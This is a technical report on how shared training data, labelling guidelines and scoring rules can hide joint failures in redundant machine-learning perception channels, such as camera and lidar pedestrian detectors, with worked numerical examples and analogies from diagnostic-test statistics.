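# Shared Test Data and Reference Labels in the Verification of Redundant Machine-Learning Systems

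## Redundant channels, acceptance tests and reference labels

A redundant system contains two or more components, called channels, that perform the same safety function, so that one can cover for another when it fails. Reactor protection systems and aircraft flight controls have redundant channels, and some designers of automated vehicles use the same arrangement for perception. For example, one machine-learning model detects pedestrians in camera images, another detects them in data from a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and the car brakes if either model detects someone. The danger is a joint failure, in which both channels miss the same person at the same moment.

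Before the car goes on the road, someone has to estimate how often joint failures will happen, and most of the evidence comes from tests. A test of a learned detector compares its output with a previously recorded answer, called the reference label or ground truth, which can be wrong. If developers train and test both channels on the same data, under the same labelling rules, a single mistake in the data or the rules can affect both channels and the test.

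### When two failure rates multiply

Suppose each channel fails on one demand in a thousand, a demand being an occasion on which the system has to act. If the failures are independent, so that a failure of one channel makes a failure of the other neither more nor less likely, both fail together on one demand in a million. This is the product rule. The general formula, which holds always, is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

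The product rule replaces the last term with P(B fails), which is valid only if the two channels fail independently. If one in a hundred of A's failures has a cause that also makes B fail, joint failures are at least ten times as frequent as the product rule predicts. If all of A's failures have such causes, the joint rate is one in a thousand and the second channel adds nothing.

The rule is attractive mostly because it saves testing. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the mathematics of redundant software, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) calculate that a tester needs about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in a thousand demands. Each further factor of ten in reliability takes ten times as many demands, so direct evidence for one failure in a million takes about 4.6 million. If two channels fail independently,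 it is enough to show that each fails no more than once in a thousand demands, which takes roughly 5,300 failure-free demands per channel. This is slightly more than 4,600 because both claims have to hold at once.

For cars the saving is larger still. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimate that direct statistical proof of better-than-human perception would require 1.5 trillion labelled frames in the best case. By their formula, two independent detectors would cut the test data about 28,700-fold. In their experiments, however, the networks were not independent, and the errors of even the most diverse ones had correlations close to 0.60. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) accepts splitting a safety target between channels to reduce effort, provided that developers verify the channels'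 independence or account for any dependence in the statistics.

Littlewood and colleagues use a model by Eckhardt and Lee, in which some demands are harder than others, to explain why two channels built by separate teams can fail together. On any given demand, the two channels' failures may be unrelated, which statisticians call conditional independence. Across all demands they are still related, because a failure of one channel is evidence that the demand was hard. The joint failure rate equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty, where difficulty means the chance that a randomly developed channel fails on a given demand. In the review's small worked example, the average channel fails with probability 0.0058. The product rule predicts a joint failure probability of 0.0000336 for a pair, but the correct figure is 0.0037, about 110 times as high.

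The second channel is still useful. Knight and Leveson ran the best-known experiment on the question, which Littlewood and colleagues describe. They had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, so multiplying their failure probabilities would underestimate how often this happens. Even so, systems that took a majority vote among three versions were, on average, ten times as reliable as single versions.

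### Random faults, systematic faults and common causes

A random hardware fault strikes one part at a time. A connector corrodes or a chip burns out, and its twin in the other channel, unless the same heat or damp has reached it, carries on. Against faults of this kind identical copies are a good defence. A systematic fault is a flaw in the design, so every copy has it, and the same circumstances bring out the failure each time. (Systematic failures still have probabilities, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, because nobody knows in advance when the circumstances will arise.)

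The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket is the standard example of redundant systems failing together. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) recounts that the rocket carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software. A numeric overflow shut down the active unit a moment after the same error had shut down the backup. The paper also describes an outage at NATS, the British air traffic control company, where a primary flight server and its standby ran the same software and stopped because of the same latent fault. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights.

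Engineers often use "common cause" and "common mode" interchangeably for such events. A common cause is a single defect or event that makes several channels fail together. "Common mode" means that the channels fail in the same way, as when two detectors both overlook a person. A common cause can also make channels fail in different ways. Fog, for example, may make a camera miss a real object and a lidar report one that does not exist.

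The errors of a trained model are systematic faults. Once its parameters are fixed, a detector that misses a person in an image will generally miss the same person in that image on every vehicle that carries it. Two copies of one pedestrian detector, fed the same images, are therefore about as safe as one. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) separates model errors from random hardware failures in its fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the failures that could cause it. The tree, drawn for a camera-based alerting function, has one entry for random hardware failures and another for insufficient performance of the learned component.

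Designers respond with diversity, using different teams, algorithms and sensors. Diversity helps only against errors introduced after the designs diverge. If separate programming teams receive the same mistaken requirement, they will all implement the mistake. Ashmore and colleagues find this warning in the aviation software standard DO-178C and in guidance from the US nuclear regulator. They also report that the supposedly separate teams on one Boeing project had to ask so many questions about the requirements that their independence was irreparably compromised.

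A learned detector gets its definition of a pedestrian from labelled examples, not from its code, so the labels largely take the place of the requirements document used for ordinary software. Two detectors trained on the same labels have therefore been built to the same requirement, however else they differ.

### Two pedestrian detectors

In a hypothetical example, a car has one pedestrian detector that works on camera images and another that works on lidar data. Different teams built them, using different network designs. The company has one labelling guideline, which tells annotators to draw a box around every pedestrian except those who are less than half visible. This rule is reasonable because people draw boxes around half-hidden figures inconsistently and disagree about where the hidden part ends. The annotators label recordings made with both sensors running at the same time, so one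 set of boxes serves both detectors.

A woman steps out between two parked vans, with only her head and one shoulder visible. She is in the recording, but she has no box under the labelling guideline. The reference label for that spot is therefore "nobody", although the true state is that a person was there. The developers train and test both detectors on labels made under this guideline.

The two detectors use different sensors, but a rule about which people to label applies to both and pushes them towards the same mistake. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) rests part of its safety argument on the claim that different sensors err almost independently. It accepts that bad weather affects both camera and lidar, but holds that their mistakes will differ, much as in the fog example above. That argument is about the physics of the sensors, so it doesn't cover mistakes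 caused by a shared labelling rule.

### From recordings to a safety claim

The evidence for a learned channel passes through seven stages, and the two channels can share something at each of them.

1. **Collection.** Vehicles drive around and record. If both channels draw on the same recordings, they share the same towns, seasons and hours of the day, and whatever never happened in front of those vehicles is missing for both.
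2. **Labelling rules.** A guideline, or labelling convention, fixes the classes, the minimum size, the visibility limit and the areas to ignore. A gap in a shared guideline affects every label that anyone makes under it.
3. **Labels.** Annotators apply the rules. The channels may share the annotators, their software, or, as with the two detectors above, the boxes themselves, in which case they also share every slip of the hand.
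4. **Training.** An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until the outputs resemble the labels. Channels can share training data, code, or a pretrained network that both teams took as a starting point. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found the risk of simultaneous errors substantial particularly where models shared algorithms, training data or foundation models.
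5. **Tuning.** Developers choose settings by looking at scores on data held back from training. One such setting is the threshold of confidence above which a detector reports a pedestrian. If both teams tune on the same held-back data, they make their compromises on the same scenes.
6. **Acceptance test.** The company runs the finished channels on a set of recordings and compares the outputs with labels. The recordings, the labels and the scoring program can all be common to both channels, and any of them may also have served in development.
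7. **Safety claim.** Analysts turn the scores into a statement about the pair, for instance that both detectors miss a pedestrian less than once in a million encounters. Here the product rule enters, if it enters at all, and anything shared at an earlier stage counts against it.

Much practical advice concentrates on the later stages. Under guidance from the University of York, the development team trains and validates the model with one combined data set, and an independent team uses a separate set for verification. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov study a converted golf cart that measures distance with a stereo camera and a lidar, and they warn against assuming that such channels fail independently. They suggest using diverse development tools, model architectures and training sets, and a test team separate from the developers.

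Their list does not include the labelling guideline. In the invented company, a separate test team with fresh recordings would remove the sharing at the first stage and much of it at the sixth. But if that team followed the house guideline, it would still not draw a box around the woman between the vans.

### Two meanings of "validation"

The York guidance uses "validating" for something that developers do with their own data, and a safety engineer could easily misread it. In machine learning, the validation set is the held-back data of stage five, on which developers compare models and choose settings. In safety engineering, validation means producing evidence that the finished product is fit for its intended use. A safety assessor should therefore be less willing to accept a machine-learning team's "validation data" than any other set as validation in the safety sense.

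Regulators use the word "validation" differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* text of the EU's AI Act follows machine-learning usage, defining validation data as data for evaluating and tuning the trained system, and testing data as data for an independent evaluation. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, instead adopts the definition then in the US device regulations, "confirmation by examination and provision of objective evidence" that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. It asks manufacturers not to call training and tuning "validation" in their submissions. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency had made the final version a priority for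 the coming year.

Because "validation" has different meanings in machine learning and safety engineering, this report uses two plainer terms. Development data are all the data that anyone has used to train, tune, debug or select a channel, including machine learning's validation set. The acceptance set is the data used to decide whether to accept a channel or a pair of channels. Both fields require that the two not overlap. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which uses "validation" in the safety sense, requires validation data to be separate from and independent of the development data, and compares this to the machine-learning practice of holding back a test set.

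### The inputs of a test and its reference labels

Keeping the two sets apart determines which recordings each contains, but a test also needs reference labels. The University of York guidance describes testing a trained model as giving it test cases and checking its outputs against "predefined expected results". In the notation of Gottschalk and colleagues, a network h receives an input x with ground-truth label y, and fails when h(x) ≠ y. On the road, it matters whether h(x) differs from the true state t, and a test measures that only where y = t. Knight and Leveson's experiment also depended on correct reference answers, since they judged their 27 programs against another program that they presumed to be correct.

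An acceptance set that contains no half-hidden pedestrians cannot show whether the detectors miss them. Testers can find such gaps by comparing the set with a list of situations that occur on roads, then send out a vehicle to record what is missing. They need to run both channels on the same inputs to observe joint failures directly, such as both channels missing the same person. This becomes a problem when developers have already used those inputs, or when the inputs come from the same narrow collection as the development data.

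When a hard case is mislabeled, the detector fails on it during the test, but its output is scored as correct because "nobody" matches the label "nobody". An inspector who checks the recordings for coverage will find plenty of half-hidden pedestrians and may well be satisfied. Collecting more data does not help if annotators label it the same way. Ten thousand more street scenes would add more people stepping out between parked vans, all without bounding boxes.

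## How a wrong reference label hides a failure that both channels share

Wrong reference labels can raise or lower a channel's measured error rate, depending on how often the channel is wrong in the same cases.

### One channel and one label

If a detector and its reference label can each be only "person" or "nobody", each input has only one wrong answer. A detector and a label that are both wrong therefore always agree, so the tester records an error only when exactly one of them is wrong.

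Let a be the channel's true error rate, r the share of labels that are wrong, and c the share of cases in which channel and label are both wrong. The channel alone is wrong in a − c of all cases and the label alone in r − c. Adding the two gives

measured error rate = a + r − 2c.

If the channel's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, the rate c at which both are wrong equals a × r, where a is the channel's true error rate and r is the label error rate. When a and r are small, c is tiny, so the measured error rate is close to a + r and nearly every label error counts against the channel. If the channel repeats every label error, c equals r and the measured rate drops to a − r. The measured rate equals the true rate when c = r/2, so a channel that repeats more than half of the label errors looks better than it is.

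With more than two possible answers, the channel and the label can be wrong in different ways, as when a detector outputs "cyclist" for a pedestrian whom the annotator overlooked. The tester still records an error in such a case, and misses a channel error only when the label gives the same wrong answer. If s is the share of cases in which both give the same wrong answer, the formula becomes a + r − c − s.

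### Two channels and one label

For a pair, the tester counts a joint failure when both outputs differ from the label. With yes/no outputs this happens when both channels are wrong and the label is right, which is a real joint failure. It also happens when both channels are right and the label is wrong, which is a false one. A real joint failure stays out of the count if the label is wrong too. Subtracting the measured rate from the true rate therefore leaves

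true joint failure rate − measured joint failure rate = P(both channels and the label wrong) − P(only the label wrong).

The first term on the right is the rate of hidden joint failures, and the second is the rate of false ones. The measured rate is too low when hidden joint failures outnumber false ones, and too high when there are more false ones.

### A test with 200 unlabelled pedestrians

Suppose the company with the camera and lidar detectors has an acceptance set of 100,000 cases, each containing a person. In 200 cases the person is less than half visible, so the annotators followed their guideline and drew no box. Both detectors miss all 200 of these people. The other 99,800 cases are labeled correctly, and in these each detector independently misses 1% of the people. The expected counts are as follows.

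| | Scored against the labels | Scored against the true state |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detector misses | 998 | 1,198 |
| Lidar detector misses | 998 | 1,198 |
| Both miss | 10 | 210 |
| Both miss, as predicted by the product rule | 10 | 14 |
| Chance that lidar misses, given that camera missed | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Correlation between the misses | 0.00 | 0.17 |

For a single channel, a is 1.198% and both r and c are 0.2%, so the formula gives 0.998%, as in the table. That is about a sixth too low. The joint count is 21 times too low because all 200 unlabelled cases are hidden joint failures and no false joint failures offset them.

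A careful team would check the product rule by comparing the number of joint failures with the number that independence predicts, or by computing the correlation between the two detectors' misses, which is zero if the misses are unrelated and one if they always coincide. Here the team finds about 10 joint failures where the rule predicts 10, and a correlation that is zero to four decimal places. Both checks use the labels to decide what counts as a miss, so the 200 cases are counted among the 98,014 in which neither detector appears to have failed. The team would have to count misses against the true state to find that a miss by one detector makes a miss by the other about 17 times as likely as the labels indicate.

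Better detectors make the discrepancy worse. If the developers cut each detector's misses on the labelled people from 1% to 0.1%, the measured joint failure rate falls a hundredfold, to about one in a million. The true rate falls only from 210 to about 200 in 100,000, or one in 500. However much the detectors improve on labelled people, the true joint failure rate cannot fall below the rate of shared unlabelled cases.

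The example makes the extreme assumption that both detectors miss every unlabelled person. A trained detector may well detect some people whom the guideline excludes. If each detector independently misses 90% of the 200, both miss 162 of them and both detect 2, which the tester wrongly counts as joint failures. The true joint count is then 172 and the measured count is 12. If each misses only half, both miss 50 and both detect 50, so the hidden joint failures equal the false ones and the measured total is correct by coincidence.

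### Label errors that no channel repeats

The 200 wrong labels could instead come from tired annotators who skip people in plain view, more or less at random. Both detectors find these people as easily as any others. In this case the detectors are independent, each missing 1% of all 100,000 people, and the true number of joint failures is 10. The measured number is about 206, because in 196 of the mislabelled cases both detectors correctly output "person" but the label is "nobody". The measured correlation is 0.16, although the true one is zero.

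The same number of wrong labels can make a dependent pair of channels look independent or an independent pair look dependent, depending on the kind of labeling mistakes. A measured correlation, such as the 0.60 that Gottschalk and colleagues found between object detectors, can therefore be too high or too low.

Models do not always inherit the errors in their training labels. Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, report that labels from user feedback or outside reviewers have higher error rates than the best spam filters, even filters trained on labels from the same source. A filter that learns from many examples can average out scattered labeling errors. Testing it against those labels will then count some of its correct answers as mistakes.

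Real label sets probably contain both sorts of error, so recording too many failures can do more harm to a safety case than delaying the product, because the excess can hide real failures missing from the count. Suppose 100 of the 200 people went unlabelled because of the guideline, and both detectors miss them, while annotators skipped the other 100 by accident. The measured joint count is 108 and the true count is 110, so the test appears very accurate. Yet 98 of the 108 recorded failures never happened, and 100 of the 110 real ones are missing from the record. If reviewers then look into the recorded failures and correct those 98 labels, the measured count falls to 10, which is a much worse estimate than before the correction.

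### How accurate the labels have to be

A tester who knows the rate of label errors, r, but not how many of them the channels repeat, can still bound the true joint failure rate. Neither term in the formula for the pair can exceed r, so the true rate lies within r of the measured one. The same holds for a single channel's error rate. In the running example, r is 0.2%. The camera detector's measured error rate of 0.998% therefore allows a true rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%, which many engineers could accept. The measured joint rate of 0.01% allows a true rate anywhere from zero to 0.21%. In both cases, the true rate is at the top of the range.

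Labels that are accurate enough for measuring one channel can therefore be useless for measuring a pair. To support a joint failure rate of one in a million this way, testers would need labels that are wrong in fewer than one in a million cases, or evidence that the channels do not repeat the label errors. Ordinary test sets are far less accurate. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong, on average, across ten widely used test sets.

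Statisticians can do much better if they may assume independence. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, assume that the annotators' error rate is known and that their errors are unrelated to the classifier's. They then derive how many cheaply labelled test samples are worth one perfectly labelled sample, and conclude that for realistic error rates the number can be surprisingly low. Under the same assumption the formula for a single channel can be turned round to recover the true error rate from the measured rate m:

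a = (m − r) / (1 − 2r).

In the running example, this correction gives 0.80%, which is further from the true 1.198% than the uncorrected 0.998%. The equivalent correction for the pair gives a joint failure rate below zero, an impossible result that can reveal shared errors. If an outside audit had established that 200 labels were wrong, and the label errors were independent of the detectors' errors, the tester should have recorded about 200 joint failures. A record of only 10 implies that the detectors repeat the label errors. But the tester needs an audit against the true state to learn r.

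Lam and Stork also derive upper and lower bounds on the true error rate for classifiers whose errors are not independent of the labels. This case is more realistic for a pair of safety channels whose training and test data were labelled under the same guideline.

### Why the same labels can still rank models correctly

Machine-learning researchers routinely use test sets with wrong labels, and the better model usually still comes out on top. The formula shows why. The measured error rates of two models on the same labels are a₁ + r − 2c₁ and a₂ + r − 2c₂. Their difference is

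(a₁ − a₂) − 2(c₁ − c₂).

The label error rate r cancels out. If both models repeat equally many label errors, the measured gap between them equals the true gap.

Chambon and colleagues tested whether errors in reference labels could put models in the wrong order. Their benchmark scores language models on program complexity, meaning how running time and memory use grow with the size of the input. Software assigns the labels by running each program on larger and larger inputs and fitting a curve. In samples of 125, the labels matched a human reviewer's for 84% of the time complexities and 82% of the space (memory) complexities. The researchers then deliberately made the labels worse. When they changed about 15% of the time labels at random, the scores of ten models fell by between 13.7% and 14.3%, and no two models changed places. In eleven of twelve such conditions, covering both time and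 memory, at most 3 of the 45 or 66 pairs of models swapped order.

In the exceptional condition, where the researchers had moved some memory labels one step towards the more efficient class, 9 of 66 model pairs swapped rank. Eleven models lost points, but Llama 4 Scout gained 5%. Before the change, 59.7% of its wrong answers had already been one step too optimistic, which was the same error the altered labels now contained. Its c was therefore larger than the other models', and it received credit for wrong answers.

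Chambon and colleagues attribute the general stability of rankings to the fact that a wrong label is wrong for every model, so it largely cancels when one score is subtracted from another. They add the condition that none of the models had trained on the benchmark's labels. Rankings are less reliable when models have done so. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports an experiment that gradually removed correctly labelled examples from image test sets, so that the originally mislabelled ones, now with corrected labels, made up a growing share. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the small network ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once that share had risen by 6 percentage points, so a developer who trusted the original labels would have picked the wrong network. According to Chambon and colleagues' summary, this happens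 because larger models reproduce more of the systematic label errors in their training data.

Even a perfect ranking of detectors does not make the measured joint failure rate accurate. Suppose that the lidar detector misses 1.5% of the labelled people instead of 1%, and that both detectors still miss the 200 unlabelled ones. The measured miss rates are 0.998% and 1.497%, and the true ones are 1.198% and 1.697%. The gap is 0.499 percentage points either way, so a team would still choose the better detector. But the same test finds only 15 of the 215 joint failures. Shared errors cancel when one model's miss rate is subtracted from the other's, but they make up most of the pair's joint failures. Because benchmarks are mainly used for ranking, experience with them is a poor guide to whether a label set is fit for a safety claim.

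### Errors that a medical test shares with its reference

Medical statisticians have the same problem, because the reference test doctors use to establish who is ill is often imperfect. They describe a new test by its sensitivity, the share of ill people who test positive, and its specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative.

One well-known worry is that a bad reference makes a good test look poor. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, repeat a hypothetical example by Valenstein in which a test with a true sensitivity of 98% appears to have one of 67.1%. A simpler invented example shows how such a gap can arise. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are infected. The reference correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 healthy patients. A new test flags 98% of infected and 2% of healthy patients, with errors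 independent of the reference's. Of the 135 patients the reference flags, the new test flags about 89, so its apparent sensitivity is 66%, although nearly all of its apparent misses are healthy patients.

This is the medical version of the tired annotators, and it depends on the two tests erring independently. Hawkins and colleagues call that "a highly questionable assumption in most cases". They cross-tabulate the true state, the reference and the new test, and show that the bias can go either way. Their made-up data contain both effects. Of 3,000 specimens, 400 are negative on both tests, and a perfect third test, applied to a sample of them, indicates that about 60 are infected and so are hidden failures. But the new test also caught about 240 infected specimens that the reference missed, and cleared about 170 that the reference wrongly flagged. Overall, the new test's true sensitivity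 is 95.6%, higher than its apparent 90%.

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, put the two effects into one formula. In slightly simplified notation it is

measured sensitivity = true sensitivity − (1 − η)(1 − Sp)J / P + [ηξ + (1 − η)ε] / P.

Here η is the share of people who are ill, Sp is the reference's specificity, and P is the share of people whom the reference flags. J is the new test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, which is positive for any useful test. ξ and ε are the covariances between the two tests' results among ill and healthy people respectively. The term with J can only lower the measured sensitivity, while the last term raises it whenever the two tests tend to make the same mistakes. In the pedestrian example every case contains a person, so η is 1 and the term with J is zero. The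 last term then raises each detector's measured sensitivity from 98.8% to 99.0%.

Subtil and colleagues suggest that a test and its reference might err together because they rest on similar biology, or because both detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. A half-hidden pedestrian is like a mild case. Subtil and colleagues also say that two tests may instead pick up different groups of patients and so tend to disagree.

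A few infections among the people who test negative on both tests can change the estimated sensitivity considerably. In *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, Alonzo and Pepe (1998) analyzed a study of 324 men and women tested for chlamydia, in which 294 were negative on both the new test and the reference, a cell culture. Of those 294, 2 were positive on a third test. Counting anyone positive on the culture or the third test as infected, Alonzo and Pepe estimated the new test's sensitivity at 0.828. The estimate would have been 0.889 if none of the 294 had been positive on the third test, and 0.667 if 9 of them (about 3%) had been.

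Trials that compare two cancer screening tests come closest to a pair of detectors scored on one set of labels. *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* (2014) describes the usual design. Every participant takes both tests. Those with a suspicious result on either test, or with symptoms later, get a definitive examination such as a biopsy, and the investigators count everyone else as healthy. A person whose cancer both tests missed, and who has no symptoms, is therefore labeled healthy, which makes both tests look more sensitive than they are.

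The ranking of two tests can also be wrong. In simulated trials with 50,000 participants, the better test had a true accuracy score of 0.78 and the worse one 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In a deliberately extreme setting, the better test sent very few cancer cases for examination and the worse test sent nearly all of them. The worse test then scored higher on average, because the cases that counted as cancer were mostly the ones it had found.

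Some statisticians use latent class analysis to estimate the accuracy of several tests from their pattern of agreement, without a reference. The method usually assumes that the tests' errors are independent given the true state. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied what happens when they are not. If two tests make the same mistakes, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are, and a third test that disagrees with them looks less accurate than it is.

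The data also cannot easily reveal the dependence. According to *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001), classical methods need results from at least four different tests to estimate accuracy and dependence together. Two channels and a label provide only three. Three yes/no results have eight possible combinations, whose frequencies must add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. A model that assumes independent errors already needs all seven, one for the share of cases that contain a person and two for the accuracy of each test. Estimating how far the tests err together therefore requires outside information.

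*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports simulations in which an unrecorded factor affected the results of two tests. Ignoring the resulting dependence generally caused only a small bias, even when the factor had a moderate effect. The dependence was strongest when a yes/no factor had a very strong effect on both tests. A visibility limit in a labelling guideline can be such a factor, because a pedestrian is either above or below it. In the running example, both detectors have a sensitivity of 99% above the limit and zero below it.

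## How test labels come to repeat the channels' errors

A hidden joint failure requires three mistakes about the same object, one by each channel and one in the label. These rarely coincide by chance. If two detectors each miss 1% of people, annotators skip 0.2%, and the mistakes are independent, all three coincide about twice in ten million cases. They coincide often only when the channels and the labels share a source of error, such as the labelling guideline, the scoring rules, the sensor that annotators work from, or a model that helps write the labels.

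### The guideline as a specification

*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports on twenty programs written to do the same job. A long system test revealed 61 distinct faults. Seven of them appeared in several programs, in as many as 14 of the twenty. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

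Two faults are not much to generalise from, but a tester may read an ambiguous specification the same way as the programmers and write down the same wrong answer. This is more likely with learned detectors if the training and test labels follow the same guideline.

KITTI, a collection of street recordings from 2012, is one of the most widely used data sets in research on automated driving. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) hired annotators to relabel it, along with Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, and COCO and Pascal VOC, two collections of everyday photographs. They found no explicit labelling policy for KITTI or COCO, so they inferred one from the existing labels. In effect, the old labels were the specification, with no written rule to check them against.

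Some omissions in these data sets arise because the labelling rules let annotators mark a group with a single label. COCO allowed one box around a crowd. The new annotators boxed every visible person separately, which partly explains why the number of people in the 5,000 validation images rose from 11,004 to 16,667. Cityscapes has a similar group label, which may explain some of the rise in separately labelled bicycles in its validation images, from 1,175 to 1,872. The original annotators may have followed their rules correctly, but a woman at the edge of a crowd, about to step off the kerb, still has no box of her own in the training or test data.

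Class definitions can leave people out too. When Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled KITTI's pedestrians for *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, they asked annotators whether each object was a real human and, separately, what the person was doing. They calculated the probability that the object was a pedestrian by multiplying the share of "human" answers by the share of answers that the person was walking, running or standing. A man who has fallen in the road therefore scores close to zero, even if every annotator agrees that he is human. KITTI has a separate class for seated people, but it originally had only 222 labels, against 4,487 for pedestrians. The 2026 relabelling found 1,030 seated people. A company that tests only the pedestrian class can't tell whether its detectors miss people on the ground.

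Cook and Klawa (2025) report in *The Achilles' Heel of AI* that labelling projects usually fix their classes at the start, and that an annotator who meets an unclear object is more likely to leave it unlabelled than to ask for a better rule. They draw on their work on large labelling projects for US defence and intelligence agencies, but give no figures for this.

### Scoring rules that remove cases

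A correct label has no effect on the score if the scoring program discards it. KITTI's annotators marked some parts of the images as "don't care" regions, where they labelled no individual objects and the benchmark does not count detections as false alarms. The benchmark also scores only objects at least 25 pixels high, or 40 pixels in its easiest category. With KITTI's camera, whose focal length is about 720 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is 40 pixels high at about 31 metres and 25 pixels high at about 49 metres, which is less than the distance a car travelling at 100 km/h needs to stop.

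Penquitt and colleagues, in their 2026 relabelling, counted the objects that had no box in the original KITTI labels, with and without such limits. These totals combine their training and validation images.

| Minimum height | Unlabelled objects in the whole image | Unlabelled objects outside "don't care" regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22,710 | 6,650 |
| 25 pixels | 4,530 | 1,865 |
| 40 pixels | 1,179 | 545 |

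Depending on the scoring rules, the same labels are missing either 22,710 objects or 545. The original data set contains 39,597 boxes, so an engineer who applied the strictest rules could conclude that only about 1% of its objects are missing. Most of the objects in the table are cars, but the rules treat pedestrians the same way.

Benchmark designers use ignored regions because annotators cannot box every person in a distant crowd consistently, and without such a region the scoring program would count real people found by a detector as false alarms. Ignoring these regions is fair for ranking detectors, but not for estimating how often they fail on the road.

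A joint failure in an ignored region counts as neither a failure nor a success. In the running example, suppose the company had marked an ignored region around each of the 200 half-hidden people instead of leaving them unlabelled. The test would then have 99,800 cases and about 10 joint failures, almost the same reassuring rate as before. This rate would be correct for the remaining cases, but it would leave out the half-hidden people, who would still be on the road.

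The evaluation rules of nuScenes, a later driving data set recorded with cameras, lidar and radar, remove every object beyond a fixed distance, which is 40 metres for pedestrians and 50 for cars. They also remove every labelled box that contains no lidar or radar points, because the object may not have been visible. If lidar and radar both miss a pedestrian, she is therefore left out of the test even if the camera has a clear view of her. The rules keep detections that contain no points, so a camera detector that finds her is scored as raising a false alarm, while one that misses her is not penalized.

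### Labels made from a channel's own sensor

Annotators draw three-dimensional boxes largely from lidar points. If the lidar receives no reflection from a distant person in dark clothing, the lidar detector cannot detect that person, and the annotator may leave them unlabeled too.

In the best-documented case, boxes are misplaced rather than missing. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to complete a scan, and all the boxes from one scan carry the same reference time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves three metres during the scan. If the annotator fits the box to the lidar points, the box marks where the car was when the laser hit it, which may differ from its position at the reference time.

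Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, found this error in two public data sets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, and in a private one. For each moving object, they searched for a physically possible path that fitted the lidar points after correcting each point for the object's motion. Compared with these paths, the original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place. The errors were mostly along the direction of travel and grew with speed. The boxes tended to be too far forward in Argoverse 2 and too far back in the other two, as the different timing of the scans would predict. Errors were as large for objects close to the vehicle as for distant ones.

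The study covers only ten sequences from each data set, and the Argoverse 2 sequences were those with the fastest traffic, so 2.5 metres is far from typical. The corrected positions are themselves estimates. The corrected boxes contain 17.5% to 30.5% more of the shifted lidar points than the original boxes, but this is weak confirmation, because the method searches for boxes that contain as many of these points as possible.

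A lidar detector trained on such boxes can learn to put its own boxes where the points are, and so agree with test labels that are wrong in the same direction. A camera detector trained on the same boxes may also learn part of the shift, since the shift depends regularly on speed and direction. Justo Miro and colleagues did not test either possibility. They moved the boxes in Argoverse 2's validation set at random, by distances similar to those they had measured, and the average precision of VoxelNeXt, a published lidar detector, fell from 30.5 to 26.0. Average precision is a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. The drop was about twice as large as VoxelNeXt's lead over the previous best detector.

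Random shifts lower a detector's score, as the tired annotators' errors did in the earlier example. The real shifts also occur in the training boxes, and a detector that has learned them scores higher. The experiment therefore shows roughly how sensitive the benchmark is to box position, but it doesn't measure how much a shift shared by the training and test boxes inflates a detector's score.

Labels that depend on lidar can also unfairly lower the camera detector's score. *AutoVDC* (2025), which uses vision-language models to find bad labels, reports 39 wrong annotations in its KITTI test data. Some mark objects that are almost completely hidden in the camera image but may be present in the three-dimensional data. The camera detector misses these objects, while the lidar detector may well find them. Such labels make the two channels look more different than they are on objects that both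 sensors can observe.

### Labels drafted or corrected with a model

Correcting a draft takes less time than drawing boxes from scratch, so annotators often start from a model's output. In the workflow Cook and Klawa recommend, the current model drafts labels for the next batch of images, and experts review the drafts that look ambiguous, novel or risky. An object the model misses has no draft box, so unless a person notices it, it enters the data as background, and the next version of the model trains on that. If the company labels its acceptance set the same way, the reference labels also omit objects the model missed. A second channel that shares a pretrained network with the drafting model is likely to miss some of the same objects.

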